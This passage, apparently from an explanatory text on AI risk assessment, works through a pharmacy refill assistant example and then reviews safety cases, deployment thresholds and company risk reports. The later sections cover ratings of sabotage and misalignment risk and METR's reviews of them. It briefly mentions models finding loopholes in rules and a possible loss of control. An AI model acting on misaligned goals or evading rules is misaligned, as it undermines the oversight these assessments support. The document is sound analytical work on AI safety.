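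A Bayesian network can include the conditions under which the misreading occurs. Suppose it happens only on scanned handwritten requests, which make up 10 per cent of the total. The analyst draws an arrow from the type of request to the misreading, and arrows from the misreading to both model calls. The yearly total stays at 110 wrong doses, but the network shows that about 100 of them come from the 100,000 handwritten requests. Pharmacists could check all of these requests in about 1,700 hours a year, a tenth of the time needed to sign every order.

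These analyses include the misreading only because someone thought of it. The beta factor remains useful for causes that nobody has identified. The IAEA describes the common-cause events in a plant's model as potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the event trees and fault trees do not show explicitly. An analyst who models the misreading as its own event should therefore remove it from the beta factor, to avoid counting it twice, and keep an allowance for other causes the two calls might share. If unidentified causes account for 5 per cent of the other 500 wrong drafts, and the second call misses all of those, the total rises from 110 to about 115. The 5 per cent is a guess until the developers have examined enough real joint misses to see how many the misreading does not explain.

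## Adding up residual risk and deciding whether to deploy

The assistant's residual risk is what remains after an analyst has counted all barriers and mitigations, and it includes an allowance for unidentified causes. Somebody at the pharmacy chain has to combine this allowance with the other entries and decide whether the total is acceptable. Checking each hazard against its own limit is easier, but a system can pass every check and still carry a large total risk.

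### Ten hazards that each pass

Suppose a reviewer accepts any hazard with a yearly probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and a system has ten hazards exactly at that limit. Whatever the connections between them, the chance that at least one occurs in a year satisfies

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

so it lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent. It is 0.1 per cent if all ten hazards always occur together, perhaps because one power failure causes them all, and 1 per cent if no two ever occur in the same year. If they are independent, it is 0.996 per cent. The expected number of occurrences is 1 in 100 a year in every case, so overlap makes bad years rarer but worse.

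With 100 hazards at the limit, the total risk could be as high as 10 per cent, even though each hazard would pass. A developer can also make a failing hazard pass by splitting it. An overdose of a blood thinner with a probability of 5 in 1,000 fails the check, but if an analyst lists ten tablet strengths separately, at 0.5 in 1,000 each, all ten pass. A limit on the total prevents this. If the reviewer allows 1 in 1,000 for the whole system and limits each of ten hazards to a tenth of that, the total stays within the limit however the hazards overlap.

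The refill assistant is practically certain to send out at least one wrong dose a year, so yearly probabilities are of little use and the chain has to add up losses instead.

### Expected losses and a common unit

Expected losses add up without any assumption about independence:

E[L₁ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + … + E[Lₙ]

A batch of badly scanned forms might cause wrong doses and delays on the same day. Such shared causes make the yearly total more variable, but its average is still the sum of the two hazards' averages. The analyst only has to avoid counting one injury under two hazards.

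The losses do need a common unit. Suppose the chain's staff now handle renewals by hand. They send out 50 wrong doses a year, and 4,000 patients run out of medicine while they wait. With the assistant there would be 110 wrong doses, the estimate that includes the shared misreading, and 1,000 patients would run out, mostly because a check had blocked a correct order. If a wrong dose costs a patient four days of healthy life on average and a gap in treatment costs half a day, the totals are

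By hand: 50 × 4 + 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,200 days

A: 110 × 4 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 940 days

The comparison doesn't depend closely on the figure of four days, which few people would defend with much conviction. The assistant adds 60 wrong doses and prevents 3,000 gaps in treatment, so it reduces total harm unless a wrong dose is more than 50 times as bad as a gap. Managers who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that it is below 50. Converting a loss of public trust into days of healthy life is much harder, but an analyst who leaves that loss out has in effect valued it at zero.

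### When the failure rate is uncertain

An expected loss also hides how much the developers know. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a system has a fault which makes it fail once in 100 requests, and that otherwise it never fails. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 requests bring one expected failure. An analyst who treats the average as a known rate will calculate the chance of at least one failure as

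1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The probability of at least one failure is 1 per cent, because 99 times out of 100 there is no fault and nothing fails. If there is a fault, about 100 requests fail.

The error always goes in this direction. For any uncertain rate p and n requests,

E[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

so using the average never understates the chance of at least one failure. It can badly understate the chance of a great many. Two measures from banking make the difference visible. As Touzet and colleagues explain, value at risk is the loss that a bank will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in the cases beyond that point.

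| Over 10,000 requests | Known rate of 1 in 10,000 | 1% chance of 1 in 100, otherwise no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 50 or more failures | Practically zero | 1% |
| 95% value at risk | 3 failures | 0 failures |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 3.5 failures | 20 failures |

The system with the uncertain rate does better under a limit on the chance of any failure or on value at risk, which excludes the worst 5 per cent of cases. A limit on the average loss in those cases favours the system with the known rate. The two systems have the same expected loss unless 100 failures together do more than 100 times the damage of one.

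The two systems also call for different next steps. If the fault exists, a trial of 300 requests has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. If all 300 succeed, the probability of a fault falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the expected number of failures in the next 10,000 requests falls from 1 to 0.05. A trial of the other system would not change the expected number of failures, because its developers already know the rate. When the failure rate is uncertain, it therefore often makes sense to deploy to a few users first, provided that somebody checks the results and the developers can withdraw the system.

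### Safety cases and confidence

Decision-makers may receive the evidence as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as having claims, which are true-or-false statements, evidence, which consists of facts such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim might be that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can establish this with certainty, so a decision-maker will want to know how confident to be in it.

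Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to answer this with numbers. They examined a small part of a published template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The main claim in that part is that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This rests on three narrower claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and they switch the model off within another day. Each needs two probabilities, one for the claim given the evidence and one for the assumption that justifies relying on that evidence. A seventh probability covers the assumption that the three claims together are enough to support the main one.

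If the seven components are independent and each has probability p, then 95 per cent confidence overall requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.993

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 per cent confidence to be extremely hard to reach for any of these components, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. With their lower, illustrative values, including 60 per cent for the monitoring claim, overall confidence was 20 per cent.

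They also tried a second method, which subtracts the doubts from 1. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent each add up to about 5 per cent, so each component again needs about 99.3 per cent confidence. They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the second doesn't need it because, as with the ten hazards, the combined doubt can't exceed the sum of the individual doubts. It can be less than the sum. If one understaffed team is responsible for all three tasks, the same weakness may cause most of the doubts, and overall confidence could then approach 99.3 per cent. A developer who doesn't know how the doubts are related therefore needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to guarantee 95 per cent overall.

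In both methods, every additional claim lowers the result, so a more thorough case scores worse. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting each claim with several different arguments where possible. If two independent arguments are each 80 per cent likely to be sound, there is a 4 per cent chance that both are flawed. However, arguments can share a flaw, just as barriers can fail together.

Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, treats unresolved doubts more strictly. A specific unanswered objection to a claim leaves that claim and every claim that depends on it unsupported, whatever the probabilities elsewhere. Such a safety case has a yes-or-no structure, like a fault tree, and the assessor adds probabilities to it.

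Confidence in a claim differs from the probability that the system will fail. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. The 95 per cent describes the forecaster's reliability. A safety claim can contain a probability of its own, and then there are two numbers to combine. If c is the confidence in the claim,

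P(failure) = c × P(failure if the claim is true) + (1 − c) × P(failure if the claim is false)

Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the argument for that claim is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would hardly change the result. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. In either case, the decision-maker also needs an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which a safety case is not designed to provide.

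Confidence in the assistant's safety can also become outdated. Lee and colleagues note that the provider of a rented model may change it without notice. The pharmacy chain could then have a sound safety case for a version of the assistant that is no longer in use.

### Three decision rules applied to the assistant

Suppose the chain's managers can keep working by hand, deploy the assistant as built, or deploy a modified version. In the modified version, the developers close the unchecked route and a pharmacist reads every handwritten request. If the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, about 19 wrong doses a year remain, and the extra step causes 200 more patients to run out of medicine.

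The managers might forbid anything that could send out a wrong dose, forbid anything that does so more than once in 10,000 requests, or choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

| Option | Wrong doses a year | Patients who run out | Days of healthy life lost | Wrong dose impossible? | Within 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 4,000 | 2,200 | No | Yes |
| Assistant as built | 110 | 1,000 | 940 | No | No |
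| Modified assistant | 19 | 1,200 | 676 | No | Yes |

A ban on anything that could send out a wrong dose rules out all three options, including the current one, so it doesn't help the managers choose. A ban works much better for a narrower event, such as an order reaching the pharmacy without both approvals. The developers can make that impossible, and no patient benefits from leaving it possible. An outright ban suits events that a design can exclude without unacceptable drawbacks.

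Only the assistant as built fails the limit of 1 in 10,000, and even that result depends on the estimated number of wrong doses. If the two calls did not share a misreading, the assistant would send out about 20 wrong doses a year and pass easily. Suppose the managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the calls share a misreading, which would mean 110 wrong doses a year, and a 70 per cent chance that they don't, which would mean 20. The average is 47, which is within the limit, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the true rate is above it. To apply a limit, somebody has to decide whether the average must be within it or whether the chance of exceeding it must be kept small.

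The modified assistant has the lowest expected loss and the manual process the highest. The threshold conflicts with this ranking if the chain can't find the pharmacists. The chain would then have to keep the manual process, which has more than twice the expected loss of the assistant as built. A defender of the threshold could reply that adding up losses treats patients as interchangeable, and that the people who receive the 60 additional wrong doses did not agree to be harmed so that others could get their medicine sooner. This objection is serious, but it also applies to the manual process, because the patients who run out of medicine did not agree to wait.

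None of the three rules accounts for the cost of safety measures. Touzet and colleagues describe a principle from aviation and other industries, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires further measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Reading the 100,000 handwritten requests takes pharmacists about 1,700 hours a year and prevents 91 wrong doses, or one for every 18 hours. Reading the other 900,000 would take 15,000 hours and prevent about eight, or one for every 1,850 hours. The chain should clearly have pharmacists read the handwritten requests, but they could probably prevent more harm by spending the other 15,000 hours on something else.

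### Guarantees and probabilities in five industries

Safety-critical industries seldom rely on a single decision rule. The five that Touzet and colleagues compared combine firm guarantees with probabilities in different ways.

- In nuclear power, a plant must withstand a fixed list of accidents. Its analysts also estimate the frequency of core damage, the probability of a radioactive release and the effects on the public.
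- In aviation, a manufacturer must show that an aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The industry rates other hazards by probability and severity.
- Banks estimate probable losses, and regulators also test them against fixed scenarios such as a severe recession.
- The US Navy certifies that its submarines will stay watertight only on evidence that somebody can verify by measurement or test. It does not accept probability estimates for this purpose, but engineers have used them to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries.
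- Cybersecurity specialists score the severity of software flaws largely without regard to how likely an attack is, while insurers want estimates in money.

Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well because a severity score is not a guarantee. The other four industries support the comparison, although their guarantees are narrower than the word "guarantee" suggests. For example, an aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may not be able to climb after losing two. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some AI harms must be zero, which is a stricter standard than any of these industries achieves.

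Besides the opacity of current models, they see three obstacles to even the narrower kind of guarantee. Nobody can draw up a stable list of credible accidents for a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses and may have abilities that its developers did not expect. A model may also find a way around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes. Finally, nobody can test a loss of control by letting one happen.

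These obstacles matter most where the danger comes from a model's capabilities. For such systems, Touzet and colleagues outline a process in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit set in advance. They leave the limit to public decision.

### Turning a probability into a trigger

To apply such a limit, a regulator would need a number that changes as evidence arrives. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose calculating one with a Bayesian network. They start from a threshold in words, roughly that AI has changed attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and divide it into measurable variables.

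Their case study is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. One variable, the increase in phishing due to AI, has four possible states. The probabilities of these states depend on other variables, such as how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well filters detect the messages. The evidence can come from model tests, incident reports and experts. In one experiment they cite, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. The last variable in the network could have states from "low" to "intolerable". In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues describe how a probability from such a network could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

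The managers of the pharmacy chain could use a small version of this. Suppose they will deploy the assistant as built only if the chance that its true rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is below 10 per cent. They initially put that chance at 30 per cent, so they can't deploy yet. The developers then run both checks on 100 real wrong drafts. They expect two drafts to get past both checks if there is no shared misreading, and 11 if there is.

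| Wrong drafts that both checks miss, out of 100 | Chance that the rate is above the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | Deploy |
| 5 | 19% | Do not deploy |
| 7 | 89% | Do not deploy |

The trigger's main attraction is that it responds sharply to evidence. Its main weakness shows in the middle row, where five joint misses would best fit a rate of about 50 wrong doses a year. That rate is within the limit, but the network allows only for rates of 20 and 110. The 19 per cent therefore looks precise, even though the two rates it is based on may both be wrong.

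This problem is greater for attacks on society than for prescriptions. Jackson and colleagues admit that there are no objective data for checking a network for intolerable risks. They suggest partial checks, such as whether experts find the structure plausible and whether the network would have predicted known incidents. They illustrate the method without proposing a number for the trigger. They think that what counts as intolerable is for society to decide and can't be settled by statistics. They add that people exposed to cyberattacks have little control over the companies and governments that create the risk, so public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards.

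Workshop participants also noted that a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, so many present models in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. An analyst can use a lower bound to compare safeguards or to show that a system is too dangerous, but not to show that it is safe enough, because the missing scenarios might take the total over the limit. The same caution applies to Murray and colleagues' estimates of the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks.

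### Thresholds and ratings at AI companies

In practice, AI companies mostly base deployment decisions on a model's capabilities. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. Most described abilities, such as discovering and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, that would require stronger safeguards. The definitions treated each ability as either present or absent and did not include a probability of harm. Many relied on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Some compared a new model with existing AI systems, so the danger could rise gradually without any single model appearing to add much.

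A few companies used numbers in their thresholds. The developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity in an early draft but later removed it. These figures make a threshold easier to test, but they measure what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

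Lawmakers have asked for more than this without saying how to provide it. According to the workshop report, Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice asks providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define the term, and specialists don't agree on which methods qualify. California's SB 53 sets damage thresholds of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion. But according to the workshop report, it covers risks that could "plausibly contribute" to such an event, which leaves the probability to judgement.

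Anthropic's published ratings are an example of how a company makes that judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of a model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence might still support "very low".

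The rating rests on eight claims, most of them graded in words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Such misalignment is graded "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Four independent pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but if all four depend on the assumption that misalignment would show up in tests, they justify little more than the best of them does alone. Because the grades are words, a reader can't calculate how strong the combined evidence is, or how independent the four claims must be to support "very unlikely".

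The report also treats three dangers separately: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that this list is not exhaustive. Three ratings of "low" cannot be added together, but if "low" meant up to 1 per cent, the total would be up to 3 per cent, which some people might no longer call low.

The research organisation METR reviewed parts of the report, working from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was the correct risk level for the models of July 2026, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected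 a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the "low" rating for July's models mainly on the grounds that the models were unable to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this kind of argument from arguments that people can control a system or that it is trustworthy. An argument from inability weakens as models become more capable, so the rating is poor evidence about the risk from later models, even if the safeguards stay the same.

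A newer case shows the difference between capability and risk more clearly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. But a company that used the threshold as its measure of risk would have had to change its assessment as soon as a model crossed it, and a company that looked only at the overall risk rating might have missed the warning.

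Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the more basic problem is that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, so it may be too early to talk of auditing them. Two malfunctions were enough to discredit the estimate that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but it is hard to say what events would show that a rating of "low" was mistaken.
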